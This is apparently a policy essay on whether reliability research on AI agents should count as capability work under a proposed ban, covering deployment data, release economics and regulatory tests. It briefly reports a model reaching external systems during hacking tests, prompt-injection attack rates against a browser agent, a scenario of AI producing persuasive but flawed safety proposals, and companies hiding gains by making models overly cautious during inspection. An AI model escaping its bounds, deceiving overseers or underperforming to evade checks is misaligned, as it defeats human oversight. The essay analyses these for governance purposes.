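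A third restriction came in August, when OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes this to an unreleased model that had reached external systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that Astra might be good enough at hacking to meet the company's "Critical" threshold. Only the first reason is about reliability. A model that could break into well-defended systems would need tight controls even if it always did what its user wanted, because the user might be a criminal.

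As models get more dangerous, a growing share of the restrictions on them may exist because of what they can do. Reliability research can't remove those restrictions, which would weaken the argument for counting reliability gains as capability advances.

### A browser agent released in stages

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is a better test of whether resistance to planted instructions leads to wider use, because Anthropic published attack success rates as it expanded access. The company announced the first trial in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) and said it would expand access gradually as its safety measures improved.

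| Date | Who had access | Successful attacks in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2%, down from 23.6% without the safeguards |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4%, compared with 10.8% for an earlier model and safeguards |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers | No new rate with this expansion |

The November figures come from *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), which used a stronger test with an attacker that adapted to the defences. The fall from 10.8% to 1.4% is therefore a fair comparison, while the 11.2% figure comes from a different test. In the earlier example of an agent that reads suppliers' emails, this fall would cut the expected loss per unchecked email from $5.40 to $0.70, less than the $2 cost of a check. A check would be worth paying for again if obeying a planted instruction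 cost more than about $14,000.

The order of events fits the premise well. Anthropic announced a policy of expanding as safety improved, measured an improvement, and expanded on the same day. Other explanations are possible, though. The November agent ran on a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, that was also better at ordinary work. Anthropic also faced competition from OpenAI, which had launched its own browser, Atlas, in October.

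The number of people with access grew, rather than the freedom each agent had. In the pilot, the agent asked before it bought or published anything or shared personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from some kinds of site, including financial services. A lower attack rate can let a company offer the same supervised product to far more people. That is commercially valuable, but only a partial example of reliability leading to autonomy.

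### How much autonomy users grant

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain, Millar and colleagues (2026) studied users' decisions using records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from Anthropic's interface for developers. They measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. McCain and colleagues concluded that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

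This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the premise. If only the models' error rates held users back, a better model should have produced a visible jump. Users may instead have been getting used to the tool or trying more ambitious projects, while Anthropic was also improving the software around the model. But better reliability could still produce a smooth curve, because people don't learn an agent's error rate on the day it comes out. If they adjust their trust over weeks of use, a sudden improvement in the model will change their behaviour gradually.

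The gap between what agents can do and how people use them also depends on the success rate chosen. METR's original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was nearly five hours, far more than the study's 45 minutes, but the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR measures how long a task would take a human, while the study measured how long the agent took. Still, users who expect an agent to succeed most of the time may be leaving less autonomy unused than the five-hour figure implies.

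New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action in advance and started watching for problems instead. Part of the difference may be selection, since people who found Claude Code unreliable would have stopped using it before they became experienced.

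The share of actions a person approves is a poor measure of supervision, because an agent can run for half an hour without asking for permission while an engineer partly monitors it. The agent's own questions also contribute to supervision. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Better calibration could therefore make an agent stop more often on hard tasks and less often on easy ones, with no obvious change in how often it stops on average.

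Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The premise predicts this, but the models also became more capable over the same months.

The records from the developer interface cover a much wider range of agents. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The researchers used Claude to classify the actions, but the records don't show what happened outside the interface, so an action with no visible reviewer may still have had one. The low share of irreversible actions fits the theory that agents first work alone where mistakes do little harm. But customers may also have kept agents away from irreversible actions because of rules that would stay in place even if agents improved.

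### What people who build agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and included 20 detailed case studies, covering 26 fields of work in all. It found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the main development challenge, largely because builders found it hard to ensure and to check that an agent's work was correct.

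Ten steps is about what the compounding formula predicts. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten in a row about 90% of the time. The owner of the invoice agent could stop checking its work if it succeeded 98% of the time, but over ten steps that would require getting 99.8% of steps right. Stopping after ten steps also limits how much damage a mistake can do before someone sees it.

But unreliability may not be the cause of the limit. Some jobs take fewer than ten steps, and a short run is cheaper, faster and easier to explain to an auditor. Builders also preferred simple methods in general. About 70% gave ready-made models written instructions and did no further training. A ban on new training methods would affect these builders mainly through the models they buy.

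About 74% of the agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them. If builders need human judgement to find out whether an agent works, the availability of skilled reviewers limits how fast they can improve it, even before it reaches customers. Research on automatic evaluation would ease this limit without changing the agent itself.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. People who build agents see technical problems every day, so they are likely to name one as the biggest problem. A company whose lawyers rejected an agent before anyone built it would not appear in the survey. Surveys of builders can show which problem builders work on most, but they probably understate problems with law, liability and connecting agents to old software.

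### Is checking the bottleneck?

Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which had more than 49,000 respondents, provides more direct but older evidence on checking AI output. In it, 66% said they were frustrated by AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took too long. Still, 84% used AI tools or planned to.

People are also poor judges of how they spend their time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) report a randomised trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

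Developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work on tasks where they could use it, even though they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. Removing all that checking would not have made up for the slowdown. The tools are far out of date and the sample was small, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. It does show why a regulator should be careful with surveys, since developers who can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time can also be wrong about which of its faults wastes the most time.

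To isolate the effect of reliability, a study of today's agents would have to vary it while holding capability constant. For example, a company could give two groups of staff the same model, show only one group a well-calibrated confidence score, and record how much work each group stops checking. The price and the law would be the same for both groups, so a difference in checking would come from the score.

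### Unreliable agents in use anyway

Some companies let agents act alone before fixing their known faults, so unreliability is not a hard limit on autonomy. Two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that planted instructions were unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared them to scams and social engineering. It kept Atlas on the market while working to make attacks harder. Anthropic also began its pilot when more than one in ten attacks still succeeded, although with only 1,000 users.

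To save money, a company may give an AI agent a larger role before the agent is good enough, as the payments company Klarna did. In February 2024 Klarna said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Poor quality later limited the assistant's role, but only partly, since Klarna kept using it.

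Companies can be quick to deploy AI when somebody else pays for its mistakes. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Such rulings make companies pay for their AI's errors, so the AI must be more accurate before a company can profitably stop checking its work. Where courts rule this way, reliability limits the autonomy of agents more, even though the agents haven't changed.

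## Arguments for and against counting reliability gains as capability advances

The effect of reliability research depends on how companies decide when to release products, and companies have differed on this so far. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of a standard, although it was more capable than earlier models. If most companies wait for a set standard, reliability research mainly makes them release products sooner. Klarna, however, gave its AI assistant a large role to save money, although the quality was too low. If most companies weigh quality against cost in this way, the research also makes the products they release more reliable. Researchers were already arguing about these effects in 2020.

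### Earlier releases or better products

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. Critch gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness (robustness to conditions unlike those in training) and to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want. Interpretability and accountability each got 8.

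Critch gave robustness a low score because he thought that companies would use progress in it mostly to release more products sooner, and that researchers in the field rarely thought about the effects on society. Companies can't sell AI that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, so they would pay for the research anyway. Critch extended the argument to alignment in general and added that if powerful systems come into use earlier, governments have less time to negotiate treaties on AI.

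Commenting on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the assumption that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. He thought it more plausible that they weigh several qualities, for example by releasing a product when its combined score for reliability and speed passes a threshold.

Suppose a company will release an agent once it succeeds on 99% of tasks. The agent now succeeds on 92%, and ordinary progress halves its error rate every year, so errors will fall from 8% to 1% in three years and the company will release it then. A research project that immediately halves the error rate would bring the release forward by a year, but the agent would be no more reliable on release day than it would have been without the project.

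Now suppose the company scores reliability and speed in points and releases its agent when the two scores add up to 160. Both stand at 70 and rise by 5 points a year. A project that adds 10 points of reliability again brings the release forward by a year, but this time half of the reliability gain remains at release.

| Release rule | Research project | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
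|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% success | No | Year 3 | 99% | – |
| 99% success | Yes | Year 2 | 99% | – |
| 160 points in total | No | Year 2 | 80 points | 80 points |
| 160 points in total | Yes | Year 1 | 85 points | 75 points |

More generally, let reliability rise by *r* points a year and speed by *s*, and let the company count each point of reliability *w* times as heavily as a point of speed. The share of a reliability gain that remains on release day is then

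*s* / (*wr* + *s*).

If both qualities improve equally fast, half of the gain remains when *w* is 1 and a tenth when *w* is 9. Critch replied that real release decisions depend so heavily on reliability that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. In that case *w* is very large, and progress in robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

Neither model covers what happens to the agent after its release. If the company keeps improving the agent, its error rate in year three under the 99% rule is 0.5% with the project and 1% without it. People who would have started using it in year three anyway therefore benefit from the project. The drawback is that powerful agents are in use for an extra year.

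A standard that satisfies one company may also be far too low for society. Critch calculated that for a million risky operations, such as giving an AI system control over something important, to have even a 55% chance of all going well, each would need to be at least 99.99994% likely to go well. If each were 99% likely to go well, about 10,000 would fail. Companies might stop paying for reliability research long before reliability reached the level that matters most for safety.

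Christiano also thought robustness was closer to the core of the safety problem than its score implied. Developers can test a system only before they release it, and they need to know it will keep behaving the same way afterwards. Many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training.

Critch's argument does not by itself support a ban. A score of 1 means the research does little to prevent extinction, and Critch wrote the post to advise safety researchers on where to spend their time. Critch opposed "censoring" the subject and thought it worth studying. The point about treaties is much weaker once a treaty is in place, although early deployment could still make the treaty harder to keep.

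### Spending reliability on more risk

People who get a safer tool may take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) applies this idea to alignment, which it defines as how far a system acts as its developer intended. The effect follows from the earlier arithmetic on checking invoices.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each process 1,000 invoices with the same agent. Checking an invoice costs $10 at both, but an unnoticed error costs $500 at the first and $1,000 at the second. The first should therefore stop checking at 98% accuracy and the second at 99%. If the agent improves from just over 98% to just over 99%, the second company should stop checking, as the first already should have.

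Before the improvement, the first company lets through about 20 errors, which cost $10,000. The second spends $10,000 on checks and catches its errors. After the improvement, the second company stops checking, and each company lets through about 10 errors, at a total cost of $15,000. Together they save $5,000, so the second is right to stop. But the damage from errors rises from $10,000 to $15,000, even though the agent makes half as many.

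An owner can also spend better reliability on longer runs. Suppose someone has to set up each run, so the owner wants as much as possible from it. A run of *n* steps earns *v* per step if every step is right and costs *L* if any step is wrong. With probability *p* of getting each step right, the expected profit is

*vnp*ⁿ − *L*(1 − *p*ⁿ),

which is highest at about

*n* = 1/(1 − *p*) − *L*/*v*.

With *v* = $1 and *L* = $50, an agent that gets 99% of steps right should work in runs of about 50 steps, and 61% of them will succeed. An agent that gets 99.9% right should work in runs of about 950 steps, and only 39% will succeed. The second agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, yet its owner chooses a higher chance of failure per run. But failed runs per 1,000 steps attempted drop from about eight to fewer than one. Whether total harm rises therefore depends on how much more work the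 owner gives the agent.

If a failed run costs $5,000 instead, the formula gives a negative number of steps for both agents, so the owner should not use either. At that cost, an agent that gets 99.99% of steps right should do runs of about 5,000 steps. An improvement that would barely show in a test of single steps therefore moves the owner from not using an agent to using one for very long runs.

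These owners bear all the harm themselves. Guest and colleagues worry more about a developer that doesn't, because it may release a system that is safe enough for its own interests but not for society's. They call this the dangerous valley. For example, suppose a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit society as a whole by $3 billion. A disaster would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer could lose at most the $20 billion it owns.

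| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result if released | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$1 billion | No | 0 |
| 2% | +$0.6 billion | Yes | −$17 billion |
| 0.1% | +$0.98 billion | Yes | +$2 billion |

The developer releases the system when the chance of disaster is below 5%, but society benefits only if the chance is below 0.3%. Research that cuts the chance from 10% to 2% makes society worse off because it leads the developer to release the system. Cutting it further to 0.1% makes society better off than if the system had never existed.

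A ban on reliability research could help or harm, depending on whether a system is already in use when the ban begins. It could keep an unreleased system at 10%, where nobody uses it, but it could also keep a system in use at 2% unless someone withdraws it. Guest and colleagues recommend controlling release instead, for example with licences that let a regulator block a risky deployment. They are confident that governments and funders can manage these problems well enough to make alignment work very beneficial overall.

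### Safety work that also speeds up AI

Even safety research that nobody misuses can speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Guest and colleagues point out that the same techniques often both reduce risk and make a system more useful. A more useful system earns more money, which can fund the next one, and engineers can use the system itself to build the next one faster.

Findings can also spread from one field to the other. Guest and colleagues cite a team that found a way for models to handle longer texts and credited interpretability research with making it possible. Guest and colleagues still expect such effects to be small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

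The AI safety company Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues the opposite, that a small early gain can have large effects later. Its example is preference training, about which safety researchers had the same argument earlier. The effect is easy to overestimate, though. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks. That lead stays the same even as the gap in capability grows, unless the gain also speeds up progress.

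The usual defence of research that advances both safety and capability is that it helps safety more. Suppose safety researchers are a tenth of the field and a tenth of what they find helps capability. They then add roughly 1% to the effort on capability, but probably speed up progress by less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power limits what they can try.

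But a favourable ratio isn't enough if some safety research has to happen in sequence. Many researchers can test today's models in parallel, but a new theory of how to control AI may need one generation of researchers to build on the mistakes of the last. If that theory takes 20 years and dangerous AI is 21 years away, bringing dangerous AI forward by two years is fatal, however much testing researchers complete in exchange.

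This objection is strongest when nothing else is slowing AI development. A working limit on training would delay dangerous AI far more than a typical reliability project would speed it up. But if the limit is likely to last only ten years, researchers have to consider what their work will make possible after the limit ends.

### What people mean by "capability"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "capabilities." One complaint is that people now use it for anything that makes AI more valuable in the near future. By that definition, nearly all successful reliability research advances capabilities, and so does cutting the price, so the word no longer helps a regulator separate dangerous progress from ordinary product development.

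Guest and colleagues define capability more carefully, calling a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. The improvement from 60% to 99% on one-day software repairs is still a capability gain under this definition, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to exempt such improvements.

It works better to split truthfulness into parts. Accuracy (having correct beliefs) is a capability, while calibration and honesty concern how a system reports its beliefs. By this division, Damani and colleagues' research on a combined reward was mainly safety work, although better calibration also helped their model choose correct answers.

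Even a clear definition would not settle how much AI could do if it stopped making things up. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that MIRI's side of the debate does not know. Building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with very few errors, so reliability problems could hold AI back for years. Reliability could also be the last thing AI lacks, in which case one clever idea could push it past a critical threshold.

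The second possibility resembles the sudden jump that MIRI's draft agreement tries to prevent. It would justify watching for a general cure for hallucinations, even if one were unlikely. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a method that makes one company's billing agent 5% more dependable, since many such methods have appeared without causing a jump.

*Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* also notes that many people are working on the problem because a solution would be lucrative. That could mean a solution is close or that the problem is unusually hard.

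### Profitable safety work

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a system safer. Some safety work instead improves the product within months, which some people call an alignment windfall. Even companies that care only about profit have a reason to do such work, so banning it would stop the safety research that companies need the least persuasion to do.

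*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, from the technology company AE Studio, compares alignment with solar power. Investment cut the cost of solar panels from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and places without much interest in the environment began buying them because they were cheap. AE Studio hopes companies will adopt alignment for the same reason, and wants governments to fund unusual ideas that the industry neglects.

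To support this, AE Studio lists ten research projects in which techniques related to alignment also improved performance. But an official who wanted to restrict alignment research could present the same list as ten examples of capability advances.

Safety work can also be profitable without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. A reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguishes several meanings of the tax, including how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI in general and how much harder it is to build a safe transformative system than a dangerous one. The first can be negative even when the second is large. An honest invoice agent may sell better than a dishonest one, but we learn little from this about how to control a system smarter than its developers.

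Guest and colleagues argue that companies will do much of this work anyway because it is commercially valuable, so governments and charities should fund research that reduces large risks more than it increases usefulness. They give detecting deception and limiting power-seeking as examples, but note that some honesty research is also very useful commercially.

If a ban on capability research left reliability research as one of the few legal ways to improve a product, companies would probably move staff and money into it from restricted work. More people would then study how to make AI honest and predictable. Agents would also become fit for unsupervised work sooner than if the ban covered reliability too.

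Companies would also have a reason to mislabel their work. A reader of AE Studio's essay warned that companies could collect alignment subsidies by presenting capability research as safety research, and Guest and colleagues have the same worry about public funding. The temptation would be greater under a ban with an exemption, because whether the research was legal would depend on its label.

### Unreliable AI as a research assistant

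Some people expect AI to do much of the research on controlling later, smarter AI. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, argues that the AI's mistakes in that research could be fatal. "Slop" here means work that looks good but is wrong. When Demski asked models for original mathematics, they often produced a convincing proof that assumed what it was meant to prove, and a better model's errors took longer to find.

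Demski imagines a method that makes a model use its knowledge consistently across contexts. In one story, its inventors keep it secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a new model proposes safety measures that are inadequate but extremely persuasive, the industry adopts them, and humanity does not survive. In the other story, the inventors publish the method. AI advances faster, but the new model gives realistic assessments of its own safety proposals, and researchers abandon the bad ones.

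Critics in the comments replied that AI that produces slop is weak AI, so making it less sloppy makes it more powerful. One critic thought that the understanding AI needs to avoid slop is also the main thing it still lacks before it becomes dangerous. If so, research that makes AI useful for alignment a day sooner also makes it dangerous a day sooner, and alignment researchers could get the same help by taking six months off and waiting for better models.

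Demski answered that slop is most dangerous where mistakes take a long time to show. People can quickly test the immediate effects of an AI's ideas for improving AI, but the long-term effects are harder to check, so ideas that only seem to work cause trouble later. A research agent can propose hundreds of ways to train a model faster, and quick experiments will reject the ones that don't work, but no quick experiment can show whether a plan will keep a future superintelligence under control. If 5% of an agent's ideas work and a test can identify them, a researcher has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works among 20. Without a test, the researcher has 20 plausible ideas, of which 19 are probably wrong.

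Demski avoids turning this into a contrast between capability and alignment research. But if capability research more often gives quick results, unreliable agents could speed it up before they were much help with alignment, which matters for the ban. The difference is one of degree, because many capability experiments are expensive, and a large training run that fails because of an agent's mistake wastes a lot of computing power. The critic's main claim could also be right if the next big advance in AI depends on the same deep understanding as good alignment research.

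Demski assumes that the leading companies will race ahead whatever safety researchers do, and would prefer them to race with AI that makes fewer mistakes. An agreement would weaken that assumption. If it slowed the race, safety researchers would have less to lose by waiting. But they would also have more time to use reliable assistants before anyone built something dangerous, so there would still be a case for developing those assistants.

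### What a cap on computing power would leave open

Many of the arguments about speeding up AI depend on companies being able to turn better products into bigger models, which a cap on training would prevent. The table shows which other effects would remain if reliability research stayed legal.

| Effect of more reliable agents | Would a cap on training stop it? |
|---|---|
| Revenue pays for larger training runs | Yes, while the cap holds |
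| Revenue pays for better algorithms and lobbying | No |
| Agents automate AI research | No |
| Secret projects need fewer people | No |
| Countries have more or less reason to leave | No |
| Agents replace workers | No |
| Owners use obedient agents to do harm | No, if existing models are capable enough |

Automated AI research is probably the most serious of these for anyone trying to prevent superintelligence. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little computing power, and agents that could run small experiments for weeks without help might find more. A ban on capability research would make using agents this way illegal, but inspectors would struggle to detect it.

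Reliable agents could also make secret research harder to detect by replacing people who might report it. Suppose each researcher on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 researchers, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If agents let five people do the same work, that chance falls to about 10%.

Reliability research could make countries either more or less likely to keep the agreement. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year from the agents that the agreement allows and could earn $200 billion from the larger models it would train after leaving, so that leaving would gain it $100 billion a year. If reliability research doubles the value of both, the gain rises to $200 billion. But if the larger models would have been reliable without the research, it may double only the value of the existing agents, and the country would gain nothing by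 leaving.

Whether reliability research makes countries more or less likely to leave a ban depends on the earlier question of whether reliability rises with capability. If scaling alone would make agents reliable, separate reliability research gives countries some of the same benefit without the larger models, so they have one less reason to leave. Otherwise, the research makes larger models more attractive.

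Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines such agreements in a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith thinks computing power is a promising point of control, but he expects limits on algorithmic research to be hard to verify and warns that a new government may withdraw its country. He also thinks agreements are less likely to win support if they allow no harmless uses of AI and offer no way to resume development.

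A wider agreement could limit use directly. The halt described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would stop the development and deployment of frontier AI until the field is justifiably confident that it can continue without catastrophe. Companies could not use a frontier agent, however reliable it became, which would close several of the channels in the table without a ban on reliability research. Agents below the frontier could still replace workers or help with secret research.

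Carlsmith thinks that because restraint may not last, its main purpose should be to give alignment researchers time to work on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. The benefits of a ban on reliability research can be roughly weighed against the risks of delay. People alive today face a yearly risk of death of about 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, each further year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

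If alignment research lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points a year, delay is worthwhile both for humanity's survival and for people alive today. If a ban that also covered reliability research cut that rate to 0.5 points, delay would still help humanity survive, but it would no longer be worthwhile for people alive today. Banning research that only made agents more convenient to use would not reduce the value of delay.

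## Tests a regulator could use to classify reliability research

A ban could leave out research that only makes agents more convenient, if officials had a way to recognise it. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting the work it covers must slow AI progress, companies must not be able to escape it by redescribing what they do, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but it would leave no computing power free for safety research. Six narrower tests are possible:

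- **Purpose:** restrict a project if the researchers aim to make general-purpose AI more capable.
- **Separability:** restrict it if it raises a model's general capability score by more than the margin of error.
- **Compute equivalence:** restrict it if matching the gain by ordinary means would take at least twice as much training computation.
- **Autonomy:** restrict it if it lets a system that is already general and highly intelligent work longer without a person.
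- **Hazard:** restrict it if it noticeably speeds up automated AI research or another danger on an official list.
- **Application:** restrict it unless the benefits stay within one use.

The twofold limit for compute equivalence is only an example. The table applies the tests to the five projects.

| Project | Purpose | Separability | Compute equivalence | Autonomy | Hazard | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
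| A. Abstention training | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Unclear | Restrict |
| B. Confidence scores | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Unclear | Restrict |
| C. Resistance to planted instructions | Allow | Unclear | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Restrict |
| D. Check and retry | Unclear | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| E. Hospital billing | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, if the method doesn't transfer |

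Every test except the one based on purpose would classify check and retry, in which an agent checks its work and retries what failed, as capability research. The method lets the same model finish longer tasks, which raises its scores, and it works as well for AI experiments as for anything else. The purpose test is inconclusive because the team could truthfully describe its goal as either catching mistakes or getting agents to do harder work.

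The separability and autonomy tests differ most on abstention training, confidence scores and resistance to planted instructions. These hardly change what a model can do at its best, but each gives owners a reason to stop watching their agents. To choose between the tests, a regulator therefore has to decide what the ban is for, and measurements can't settle that question.

The application test restricts the same three projects because their methods are general. It is strictest with the most widely applicable safety research and most lenient with hospital billing. A government that joined the ban to protect jobs would want the opposite, since a dependable billing agent would replace billing clerks.

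### Purpose

An official can apply the purpose test just by reading a project proposal, but the result may be wrong in either direction. A student's project would fall under the ban if the grant application called better calibration a step towards more capable AI, even if the project used a tiny model and changed none of its answers. A team that sincerely wanted to reduce hallucinations would be exempt, even if its method turned out to let agents run AI experiments for weeks.

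Companies could defeat the test by rewriting their proposals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how much of their computing power goes to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. They count any computing power that improves capabilities, regardless of intent and even if the work also helps safety.

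To establish a project's purpose, an inspector would need the team's records as well as its proposal. The best evidence is probably the score the team uses to decide which changes to keep. A team that says it works on honesty but discards every change that doesn't raise its coding score is working on coding.

### Separability

To apply the separability test, an inspector compares a model before and after the project, giving both versions the same computing power per task. The regulator needs to know how one project changed one model, which a correlation across many models would not show.

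The inspector has to make both versions answer every question. Otherwise a team could hide a real improvement by making the new version too cautious, which would keep its score flat, and then reduce the caution after approval. The inspector would need both versions' parameters, tests the company had never seen, and permission to retrain the models briefly to bring out hidden ability.

The choice of benchmark can lead a regulator to restrict research that a ban should not cover. For example, an official who looked only at AgentDojo would restrict the Meta-SecAlign training, a security fix that trains models against planted instructions.

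A regulator could wrongly exclude research from a ban because each project's capability gain is too small to detect. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15.5 points a year before growth sped up in 2026. A comment on the article quotes Anthropic as saying that a model 1 point above the trend was within the error bars. A method that added half a point would therefore go undetected, but 20 such methods would add 10 points, or nearly eight months of progress at the pre-2026 rate. A company could also split one large project into 20 small ones to avoid the ban.

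### What Anthropic's capability measures would register

Kaplan's December 2026 paper discusses two measures that a regulator could use for this test, pretraining loss and a capability index.

Pretraining loss would not reflect any of the five projects, because they all start from a model that has finished pretraining. It can also rank finished products in the wrong order. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 on the index despite having a lower loss, which should indicate a stronger model.

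Companies can also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its capability.

The second measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which the index is based, models the score *p* of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* as

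*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Solving for capability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *a*.

Suppose a benchmark consists of the one-day software repairs from the earlier example. Raising an agent's success rate from 60% to 99% adds 4.2/*a* to its implied capability, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.4/*a*. On this benchmark, the index would count a pure reliability gain as a very large capability gain, although the other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the overall score.

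The index would miss other kinds of reliability. On most benchmarks, abstaining can't raise the score. The index doesn't include confidence scores, and it counts resistance to planted instructions only if a benchmark includes attacks. Of the five projects, the index would clearly register only check and retry.

The index is also least dependable for nearly perfect agents. In the formula, the logarithm is 4.6 at a score of 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%, so anyone calculating the index has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the value chosen affects the results. Under the formula, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% adds more to a model's implied capability than a rise from 50% to 90% does.

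Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has points that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, an official could show that a project raised a score but not, as the MIRI agreement requires, that it raised capability "significantly".

According to oaoage, rather than rely on one number, Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure would reflect reliability gains that made research agents more useful, even if no benchmark did.

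### Compute equivalence

Under an agreement that caps training computation, a regulator could measure research in terms of computation too. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023) proposed measuring a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does.

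If every tenfold increase in training computation adds 5 points to a test score and a new method adds 3, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(3/5), or about 4. A model trained with the method at the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would then score about as well as one trained without it at four times the cap.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One type of technique, choosing the best of several answers, resembles check and retry. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters, paired with a second model to score its answers, slightly outperformed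 one with 175 billion.

Compute-equivalent gain can be badly misleading when it is calculated from a safety score. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic. If more training compute makes sycophancy worse, no amount of it can match training that reduces sycophancy, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. A regulator who used a sycophancy score would then restrict a pure safety improvement as if it were an enormous capability advance. A general capability score avoids this mistake. Abstention training would have a gain of about 1 on such a score, meaning no improvement.

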